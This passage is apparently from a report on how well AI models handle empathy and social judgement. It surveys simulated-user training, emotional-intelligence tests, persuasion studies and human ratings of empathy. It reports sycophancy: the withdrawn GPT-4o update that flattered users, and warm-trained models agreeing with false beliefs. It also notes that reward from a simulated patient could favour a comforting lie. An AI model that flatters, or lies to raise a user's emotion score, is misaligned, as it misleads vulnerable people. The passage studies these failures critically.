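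The researchers call the emotion score "verifiable" because the simulator derives it by fixed steps from the user's character, goals and conversation so far. That makes the score repeatable, but it is still a language model's estimate of how someone would feel. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the user in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce replies that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly.

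Huang and colleagues retested several methods on the same small model, with three other models as judges. One of the methods was *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to grade a reply from both the helper's side and the recipient's. Of the benchmarks, SentientBench uses simulated users, as RLVER's training did; EQBench3 uses role-play and analysis of transcripts; and EMPA tests whether support suits the particular person. The table gives the lowest and highest of the three judges' scores.

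| Test | Original model | PERM | RLVER | RLVER with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | 8–32 | 9–27 | 47–65 | 91–99 |
| EQBench3 | 32–43 | 35–49 | 32–44 | 38–60 |
| EMPA | 15–23 | 15–17 | 15–26 | 38–96 |

RLVER's large gain on SentientBench nearly disappears on EQBench3, where no judge scored it even two points above the original model. PERM made modest gains on EQBench3 but negligible ones on SentientBench. CARE improved all three scores, but on EMPA the same trained model scored 96 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge and 38 with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro belongs to the same family as the model that graded replies during CARE's training.

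Model size still seems to matter. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader, a CARE-trained model with 32 billion parameters scored 76 on EQBench3, compared with 56 for the smaller, older one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is fifty times larger than the 32-billion-parameter model, scored only slightly higher, at 78, when grading itself.

How much a model learns also depends on which simulated users it practises with. When Wang and colleagues trained their model on more guarded simulated users, it did worse, even in tests with equally guarded users (45 points instead of 60). A model that nearly always fails learns little about what would have worked. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varied how readily simulated users open up, how upset they are and how much they trust the model, then gave the model more practice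 with the kinds of user it satisfied about half the time. A model with 8 billion parameters rose from 54 to 79 points, 7 more than when the same number of practice conversations was spread evenly. *EIBench* (2026) makes the feedback more precise by rewarding each reply for the change in the simulated user's distress and willingness to engage.

Real users behave differently from simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, lacked realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing. Both studies used practical tasks, so they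 don't show how well a simulator imitates a frightened patient.

Even a perfectly realistic simulated patient would have a serious limitation, because the simulation ends with the conversation and no consultant later tells him the truth. If a model falsely tells him that his scan was clear, his emotion score rises and the model is rewarded. A simulator with a hidden intention to learn the truth could mark down an evasive answer, but it would need the scan result to mark down a lie.

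### When users approve of the wrong answer

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Four days later it started withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

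The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much the buttons contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

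OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company relied on the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

### The cost of warmth

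In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran a controlled experiment to test whether a friendlier manner makes a model's answers worse. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then gave the original and retrained models the same questions on medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

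The warm versions made more errors on all four sets of questions, by between 4.9 percentage points (general knowledge) and 8.6 (medicine). The original models' error rates had been between 4% and 35%. The paper's summary speaks of increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was 7.4 points. It grew under conditions that resemble a hospital ward at night:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
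|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says that he feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects him, while the warm model's reply expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on knowledge, so the training hadn't simply damaged them. Shorter answers accounted for little of the difference. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. Merely instructing a model to be warm also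 caused errors, but fewer and less consistently.

The rewritten replies were supposed to be as accurate as the originals, so the models apparently learned more from them than a warm tone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often write warmly when they are avoiding disagreement or softening a hard truth. A model that has learned this association may pick up those habits along with the warm style. The researchers also suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training.

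The researchers propose using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, which could plausibly reduce the problem.

Nurses can be both kind and accurate, so the trade-off between kindness and accuracy is a default that developers can try to change. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

Later work finds that a user's emotions also affect how models respond to questions that aren't factual. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) kept a user's situation the same and changed only how the user presented it. Asking for validation or adding emotional pressure often made models more sycophantic, while presenting the opposing view tended to make them less so. A good adviser changes her tone for an upset person but not her opinion of what happened. Warnings may not protect users from sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic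 Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a preprint by Ibrahim, Cheng and others reporting that warnings change how people perceive sycophantic AI but not how much it influences them.

More inference compute can make a model more sycophantic when it has been told to please people, because the extra computation goes towards that goal. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), researchers told models to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback. All the model families shifted towards sycophancy, with the sharpest change between no reasoning and a small amount of reasoning.

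Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive the models' replies. A reply such as "It's natural to worry at this hour" could be flattery, tact or a plain fact, and a man reading it on a hospital ward might be better able to tell which than a grading model.

### Persuasion as a measured social skill

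Persuasion is easier to score, because researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after they talk to a persuader. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues found steeply diminishing returns in persuasiveness as models got larger. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that their larger 2025 study found that the number of facts in the replies mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the individual.

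In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert humans in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated a British policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The expert debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

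| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a non-political chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached champions disappeared, though matching them still made it a very good persuader. People also felt less understood by the slower AI, by 7 points on a 100-point scale, so long answers may partly explain why they had felt understood before.

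In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

These results support the claim that general ability can extend to a social skill, because the researchers gave general-purpose models instructions but didn't train them to persuade. Persuasion also has something in common with empathy. A persuader has to follow and respond to what the other person says, and success depends on a change in that person.

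But a persuader knows before the conversation starts what the other person should come to believe, whereas the nurse has to work out what would be good for the man. The method that won these contests, presenting many facts, would also work badly at his bedside, because he would not want to hear 37 facts about pancreatic masses at two in the morning. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones, so rewarding a model for changing minds would not train it to be truthful.

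### What a transcript leaves out

When a patient asks a nurse about his scan at night, a transcript records the question but leaves out his flat voice and the half-minute he waited before asking. The nurse can respond by sitting down and saying nothing, but a chatbot that has to reply at every turn can't learn to do that from text. Such conversations are also private, so little of what good nurses say in them reaches the web.

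Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. The AI may not have the same advantage over a doctor whom the patient already trusts.

Voice, video and long-term memory could fill some of these gaps. The gaps seem small for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations made them no more persuasive. Those studies didn't measure comfort, which may depend much more on a voice or a face. Memory has had mixed effects. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it generally did. A model that remembers a man's fears can use them to prepare him for the consultant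 or to tell him what he hopes to hear, and its training reward affects which it learns to do.

A recording also doesn't include what happens later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the people in their experiments again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A developer who rewarded models for the first donation would have trained them for an effect that didn't last.

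Hospitals could collect this kind of feedback by asking patients a month later whether someone had told them too much, too little or at the wrong time. But a ward that followed up five patients a week would have only 260 answers after a year, about a tenth as many as the comparisons Huang and colleagues used for CARE. Faster chips will speed up simulated patients, which can already answer thousands of times a day, but won't shorten the month-long wait for real patients' answers.

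## Tests of emotional understanding and situational judgement

Psychologists can measure social skill much faster with written tests than by following up patients. They describe a situation, offer several responses, and compare a person's choice with an answer key. Employers have used these situational judgement tests for decades, and many tests of emotional intelligence work similarly. In Britain, scores on one such test help determine which doctors may train as general practitioners or psychiatrists. *Artificial Professionalism* (Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that candidates increasingly use language models to prepare for it. A model can complete a test in minutes, and several models have outscored people. How much those scores mean depends partly on where the answer key came from.

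### How an answer key works

Suppose a test for nurses includes this item (invented, like the figures that follow):

*A patient had a scan this afternoon. You have read the report, which says he probably has cancer. The consultant will see him at nine. At 2 a.m. he asks you whether the scan found anything. Which response is best, and which is worst?*

- (a) Tell him the scan looked fine, so that he can sleep.
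- (b) Tell him that only the consultant can discuss results, and that he should try to rest.
- (c) Ask what he has been worrying about, tell him the scan found something that the consultant will explain at nine, and offer to sit with him.
- (d) Tell him the report describes a probable cancer of the pancreas.

The test writer now needs a scoring key. She could ask ten palliative-care nurses to rate each response from 1 to 5 for effectiveness and average their ratings. Or she could ask 100 members of the public and use the majority's answer.

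| Response | Nurses' average rating | Public: best | Public: worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Says it was fine | 1.3 | 12 | 35 |
| (b) Refers him to the consultant | 3.1 | 47 | 8 |
| (c) Asks, tells him a little, stays | 4.5 | 36 | 4 |
| (d) Tells him everything | 2.2 | 5 | 53 |

By the expert key, (c) is best and (a) is worst. By the majority key, (b) is best and (d) is worst. Test-takers get a point for each correct choice and lose a point for each choice that is exactly backwards, such as naming the worst response as the best. Three people might score as follows:

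| Choices | Expert key | Majority key |
|---|---|---|
| Best (c), worst (a) | 2 | 0 |
| Best (b), worst (d) | 0 | 2 |
| Best (d), worst (a) | 1 | −1 |

The person in the last row, who values honesty above everything else, scores higher than the person in the middle row on one key and scores lowest on the other.

Nobody can score higher on a majority key by being wiser than most people. The highest score goes to whoever best predicts the popular answer, which language models learn to do from text. An expert key is usually better, but it hides disagreement among the experts. The average of 2.2 for telling the man everything could come from two nurses who gave it a 5 and eight who gave it a 1 or a 2. The two may have known patients who lay awake because nobody would say "cancer", but the key doesn't reflect that experience.

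Some authors derive the answer key from a psychological theory instead. In one published item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose what he most likely feels. The theory links each emotion to a way of seeing events. It links relief to something bad ending, so relief is the correct answer.

Whatever the method, the highest possible score on such a test is full agreement with the answer key. A model that "beats humans" has agreed with the key more often than the people who took the test did. That is still an achievement, since those people had the same chance to agree with it.

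### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

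The researchers took the human averages from earlier studies that first tried out the tests, mostly on students. Later in the project, they gave the tests, two of them in short versions, to 467 British and American adults for another purpose. The last column of the table shows how these adults did.

| What test-takers do | Models | People, earlier studies | People, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
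| Choose the most effective action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% | 69% (short version) |
| Name the emotion someone probably feels | 78% | 60% | 63% (short version) |
| Name two mixed emotions from a longer story | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| Choose what they would think when upset at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Choose what they would do when someone else at work is upset | 75% | 45% | 54% |
| Average | 81% | 56% | 62% |

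With the newer samples, the models' lead shrinks from 25 points to about 19, which is still large. Every model scored more than one standard deviation (the typical distance of a person's score from the average) above the earlier human average.

The models' biggest lead over people, on managing one's own emotions, may not reflect greater knowledge. In one item, you finish an important project and your boss complains that you neglected the others. You choose two of four thoughts, such as remembering the client's praise or deciding that your boss is always unfair. Two of the thoughts are helpful, and each earns half a point. Random choices would average 50%, and people scored only 54% to 56%. It seems likely that adults can recognise a helpful thought. They were probably reporting honestly how they would react, even when that reaction was unhelpful. A model has no bad habits of its own to report,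 so it can pick the thoughts that sound healthy.

Schlegel and colleagues point out a similar difference between what people can do at their best and what they usually do. People get tired or distracted, and sometimes they would rather not know what another person feels. The researchers suggest that a model could perform at its best every time. That would matter when, for example, a nurse on a night shift knows what to say but is too exhausted to say it well.

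Earlier work found that a model's strengths could be uneven. In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a well-known test three times. The average person scores 100 on this test, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. GPT-4 scored 117 to 128 at understanding emotions and 103 to 110 at managing them. It scored only 85 to 88 at using emotions to help with thinking, which includes questions about which mood would suit a particular activity and how emotions relate to physical sensations. The researchers also asked it to explain 25 of its answers. Nineteen of these answers were correct, but for five of the 19, GPT-4's explanation did not explain the answer.

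### Judgement at work

The best-known comparison on situational judgement is *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024), which used a German test of teamwork with 12 situations and four responses to each. In one, you and a colleague are arguing about how to do a shared task, and the options include bringing in a mediator and standing your ground. Test-takers choose the best and worst responses, and the scoring is the same as in the invented item about the scan, so totals run from −24 to +24. The answer key came from 109 team development consultants, who had almost 16 years of experience on average.

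The human sample was 276 applicants for pilot training, aged 18 to 29 and mostly male. They took the test as part of their selection, so they had good reason to try hard. Such applicants also tend to score higher on such tests than the general population.

| Test-taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 |
| You.com's assistant | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 |
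| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 |

The top three chatbots did significantly better than the applicants, and the other two did about as well. But the chatbots also had some odd failures that the averages don't show. In one situation, 59% of the applicants found the best response, while the five chatbots never did in a combined 50 attempts. In another, the chatbots found it 90% of the time, compared with only 26% of the applicants. Two of the chatbots sometimes called the same response the best on one attempt and the worst on another, and someone asking for advice only once would have no way of noticing.

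Newer systems have scored close to full marks on some tests. *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* tested models on 40 practice questions like those in American medical licensing exams. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got 39 right, GPT-4o got 35 and GPT-4 got 30, while people using the question bank averaged 64%, or about 26. The researchers asked each model "Are you sure?" and counted only its final answer, so the scores reflect any changes made under this mild pressure.

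A score of 39 out of 40 is of limited use for forecasting, because a later model can improve on it by at most one question, however much better it has become at dealing with patients. The argument from computing power depends on a rate of improvement, and forecasters can no longer measure that rate with a test on which models already get almost full marks.

### Memorised and conventional answers

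A model might do well because the test was in its training data. This is a reasonable suspicion, since the full lists of items for three of the five emotional intelligence tests are available online. Several points count against it as the main explanation, though they don't prove that the models had never seen the material. Mittelstädt and colleagues chose their test because its key is available only on request. Vzorin and colleagues used a Russian version because there is less Russian text from which a model could have learned the answers. In the study by Schlegel and colleagues, the models did best, at 86%, on a test whose items are under copyright.

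Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and their answers. They asked 434 people to compare its 105 new scenarios with the originals. By the researchers' standard, 88% did not closely resemble any original. When other people took both versions, they agreed with ChatGPT's key 63% of the time and with the psychologists' key 62%. A model that had only memorised old questions could not have done this. The new tests varied in quality, though. One was so easy that people got 93% right, and on another they got 47%.

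Even models that had never seen the tests would have learned from thousands of advice columns and management books that teach the same lessons. This is a legitimate way to learn, since nurses learn from books too. But it raises the possibility that models succeed by choosing whatever response sounds considerate and mature, and that such responses earn marks under the answer keys.

A preference for accommodating responses cannot fully explain the models' scores on the test of handling other people's emotions at work. In one of its 20 items, a colleague tells you in tears that he has lost his job, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. Each item offers five responses, which correspond to five styles of dealing with conflict: giving way, working together, compromising, competing and avoiding. Each style is correct in four items, so always choosing the most accommodating response would score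 20%. The models averaged 75%, so they must have used the details of the situation to tell when accommodation was a mistake.

The charge of conventionality is harder to answer where cultures differ. The tests come from Australia, Switzerland and Germany, and both research groups warn that high scores may reflect agreement with Western experts. This concern is serious because Ziems and colleagues found that a model's general ability is a much better guide to how well it predicts opinions in Canada than in Myanmar. In some families, relatives expect to hear a diagnosis before the patient does. If the nurses who wrote the answer key think that is wrong, a model that respected the expectation would lose marks, and a nurse who knew the family might too.

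### Changing a detail

A good judge should change her answer when something important changes, and only then. Models missed some important changes in the altered stories that De Haan and colleagues gave them, such as the one about Adu's flower.

Models can also react too strongly to a change that doesn't matter. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and two older models evaluated a character's judgement in versions of a story that differed in the profession they mentioned. They could side with going by the statistical odds or with treating people equally. These are the shares that sided with the odds:

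| Profession in the story | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 36–42% | 61% | 0% |
| Construction worker | 36–42% | 1% | 44% |
| Butcher | 36–42% | 0% | 4% |

The people look far steadier than the models, but the comparison favours them because their figure combines many individuals with different opinions. Some of them, like the models, might have answered differently about a butcher than about a firefighter, and their changes could have cancelled out. Running one model 200 times is more like asking one person 200 times.

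The inconsistency matters more in a model for the same reason. If one nurse is unusually brisk with construction workers, the nurse on the next shift probably isn't. A hospital that used a single model on every ward would expose all its patients to the same quirk, and anyone who chose the model by its average score wouldn't know about it.

### Two games against an opponent

Written tests present someone else's beliefs as part of a story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether models could use beliefs about an opponent to decide what to do. They compared 251 people with 2,099 runs from four model families.

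In the first game, the player was an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. Shirking was the better choice if the employer didn't inspect, and working was better if it did. The employer was a program based on how people had played before. It tracked the employee's habits and estimated what the employee would expect it to do next. An employee who always shirked would soon face an inspection in most rounds.

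Most of the models made this mistake. DeepSeek's model shirked in almost 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95%. The researchers then told the models to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Player | Points per round, ordinary instruction | Points per round, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
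| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

The special instruction, which added one request and used a little more inference compute in each round, raised GPT-4.1 from well below the human level to matching it, with no new training. Without that instruction, GPT-5, which reasons before answering anyway, did about as well as people. A forecaster who had tested GPT-4.1 only with the ordinary instruction might have concluded that reaching the human level would take a bigger model.

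Making a prediction in each round seems to have helped the models partly by breaking their habit of doing the same thing every time. Across people and models, groups that switched more often also tended to earn more. Better predictions of the opponent don't fully explain the gain. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices more often than chance, but DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse, even though its earnings rose by more than half.

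The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each kind of opponent. The simplest opponent didn't reason about the player. The next predicted the player's move and tried to beat it, and the most sophisticated also took into account that the player might be predicting its moves. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. It also did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. DeepSeek did worse than people overall. Telling it to predict first made no difference to its total, though its score dropped less against the harder opponents.

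GPT-5 had some advantages over the people. In both games the models could see a record of the last ten rounds, which the people had to remember. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the comparison stronger. The models also had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose in rock-paper-scissors and four in the employee game. The people thought they were playing against another person, so they may have looked for human habits that a program didn't have.

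Even so, the games are better evidence than the false-belief stories of using beliefs about others, because the players had to keep acting on those beliefs and got immediate feedback. The games are less like a ward, though, because their rules define exactly what counts as winning.

### Judges, precedent and sympathy

Law offers cases in which experienced professionals disagree about the right decision. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an earlier experiment with 31 American federal judges, using GPT-4o in place of the judges. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the material came from a real war crimes case before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the experiment, the defendant appeals against his conviction. There are four versions, because the researchers varied two things:

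- whether the papers portray the defendant sympathetically;
- whether the lower court's decision agrees with precedent, meaning how courts have decided similar cases before.

GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

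Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so the human result is less certain than the model's. Posner himself has described sympathy's influence on the judges as marginal.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner reported a follow-up on a different problem, how courts decide which law applies when an accident or a contract involves several places with different laws. Human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made mistakes about the facts or the law. The AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

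If decisions were scored against the law, the models would win easily, but Posner doubts that this makes them better judges. He noted that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In his view, models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions, which give the formal reasons for a decision and leave out much of what influenced the judge. A Washington Post commentary, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the first experiment showed either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom.

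The experiments can't settle whether sympathy is a bias or part of good judgement. A judge who goes easier on a defendant because he has a pleasant face is plainly biased, but if she does it because he risked his life to protect prisoners, many people would call it good judgement and might want the law to allow for it. Counting sympathy as an error assumes that it has no place in the case, which is the point in dispute. A nurse faces the same question when a desperate man wants results that hospital policy allows only the consultant to give.

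A sympathetic user might still influence GPT-4o, even though a sympathetic defendant didn't. Unlike a defendant in a case file, a frightened patient can thank the model or argue with it. OpenAI withdrew an update to the same model that had made it sycophantic.

Different models give opposite advice on another contested legal question. Suppose a supplier has promised you a delivery, then gets a better offer from someone else and can pay you enough to cover your loss. Some legal scholars think the supplier may as well break the contract, while others think the promise should carry more weight. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 such decisions by five leading models. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

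By contrast, the six models that took the emotional intelligence tests gave very similar answers. Models seem to agree on questions that have a conventional answer but can differ widely on those that don't. Anyone predicting that machines will match human judgement on contested questions would therefore also need to specify which machine they mean.

### Choosing a response and producing one

The invented item about the scan lists asking the man what he has been worrying about as an option, so the test-taker only has to recognise that this is a good idea. A nurse on the ward isn't shown four options, so she has to think of the question herself and find the words for it. Mittelstädt and colleagues say that models may be able to recognise and recommend good behaviour, but that this doesn't mean they would behave well.

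People who do well on situational judgement tests tend to do somewhat better at their jobs and in teams. A nurse who knows the right response has often learned it by trying other responses and seeing how patients reacted. A model that learned the answers from text may not have the ability that usually comes with them in people. Even for people, there is little evidence on whether higher scores mean better care for patients. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of tests in which candidates write or speak their own answers, found that researchers had mostly compared scores with results during selection or training, and rarely with later performance in the job.

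*SI-Bench* (2025) used conversations between people to compare how well models analyse a conversation with how well they reply in one. The leading models scored about two points higher than a human expert at analysing the speakers' motives and attitudes, but most models scored at least a point lower than the expert at writing the next reply. This fits the idea that models can't make full use of their understanding of a conversation when they reply. However, the expert was a single graduate student with a background in psychology, and the models' analyses were longer and more detailed, which may have raised their scores.

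The expert's replies got lower marks when the expert had to write out an analysis first, which suggests that analysing and replying are partly separate skills in people as well. A similar requirement helped GPT-4.1 in the employee game. On Dreyfus's account, experienced nurses mostly just see what to do, and having to spell out the reasons could hinder them.

In at least one field, human experts do much better than models on open-ended questions. *EuroExec* (2026) put 413 complex questions about business decisions to leading models and human experts. An answer counted as a solution if it covered at least 60% of a checklist and earned three out of five for overall quality. The best models solved about half of the questions, and the experts solved more than 90%. Business decisions are very different from caring for patients, and expert graders may prefer answers written the way experts write.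 Still, the models were recent, and they did much worse than models do on multiple-choice tests.

Tests can also avoid rewarding conventional answers by scoring predictions against what actually happened. *Edustories* (2026) collected teachers' accounts of real classroom problems and asked models and human experts to predict how each case turned out. The experts were right 57% to 64% of the time. The best model, Qwen-3-30B, reached 58%, level with the weaker experts, and the worst got 46%. The models had particular difficulty telling lasting successes from those that soon faded, while the experts recognised 72% of the lasting ones.

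Even an outcome key can't show whether another approach would have worked better, or whether the result was worth what it cost the child.

When a test has no answer key, someone has to judge the quality of the replies, and researchers disagree about whether a model can do it. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) compared several possible AI graders with professional counsellors. Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out for marking down replies that were "correct but formulaic", as the counsellors did. However, *EuroExec*, whose experts spent more than 4,000 hours on the evaluation, found that AI graders missed critical information and failed to reproduce the range of opinions among human graders.

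## Studies in which people rate empathy

Most studies that compare machines with people on empathy rely on human graders. Researchers collect messages from people who are ill or upset, get one reply to each from a person and one from a language model, and ask readers to score the replies. Readers in blind studies don't know who wrote each reply, while those in labelled studies are told, sometimes falsely. Both kinds of study measure perceived empathy, which is how caring the words seem to the reader. The scores don't settle whether words with no feeling behind them count as empathy.

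### Doctors on a public forum

The best-known early study is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can ask a medical question and doctors answer for free. In December 2022 they put the same questions to ChatGPT, which had been released three weeks earlier. Three health professionals compared each doctor's reply with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, making 585 evaluations.

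The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply to the doctor's 79% of the time. On a scale of 1 to 5 for "empathy or bedside manner", ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.65 and the doctors' 2.15. In one case, a person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The doctor wrote that it sounded as if the person would be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT wrote that it was sorry to hear about the bleach, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, described the symptoms that would need a doctor, and added that blindness was unlikely. ChatGPT's reply scored 4.67 for empathy and the doctor's 2.33.

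These doctors are a weak standard for comparison. They were volunteers writing to strangers, and a quarter of their replies were 17 words or shorter. Ayers and colleagues also acknowledge that the evaluators were co-authors, which could have biased them, and that the rating scale was unvalidated. Outperforming these replies is little evidence that a machine can match a palliative-care nurse, or even the same doctors writing to their own patients.

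### Trained listeners and pooled results

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) used a stronger human comparison. In two of its four experiments, the human writers were five volunteers from a Toronto helpline, trained to support callers in crisis. They and GPT-4 replied to short descriptions of good and bad experiences, and members of the public rated the replies for compassion on a five-point scale. In the experiment that told only some readers whether a reply came from GPT-4 or a human, GPT-4's lead was 0.83 points among readers who weren't told and 0.38 among those who were. Readers who weren't told preferred GPT-4's reply 74% of the time, and those who were told preferred it 62% of the time. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

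Readers rated the crisis responders no higher than five ordinary people, but the researchers had picked those five from a group of ten for writing compassionate replies. The responders' training may add nothing. More plausibly, writing a paragraph to an imaginary stranger gave them little chance to use it, because they work by telephone, where they can hear whether a caller has stopped crying.

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that used questions from real patients. AI scored significantly higher in 13 of them. To combine studies with different scales, they used the standardised mean difference:

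*d* = (AI's average score − humans' average score) / standard deviation

Across 13 pooled studies, AI replies scored higher for empathy than human ones by 0.87 standard deviations (*d* = 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply has a 73% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human one. This chance is Φ(*d* / √2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean.

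The individual results vary enormously:

| Who replied, and to what | AI model | *d* (positive favours AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers, to complaints | GPT-4 | 2.08 |
| Volunteer doctors, to Reddit questions (Ayers and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 |
| Mental health professionals, to questions on social media | GPT-4 | 0.97 |
| Nurses at a hospital reception desk | GPT-3.5, supervised | 0.79 |
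| Doctors, nurses and other staff, to their own patients | GPT-4 | 0.48 |
| Neurologists, to common questions about multiple sclerosis | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 |
| Dermatologists, to their own patients | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 |

Howcroft and colleagues estimate that 97% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average of 0.87 poorly predicts the result in any particular ward. Only two of the studies had staff reply to their own patients with the records in front of them. One found a modest lead for AI, and the other found a large lead for the dermatologists. The neurology study, the only one to use a validated questionnaire, found the smallest lead for AI, but it covered just four questions.

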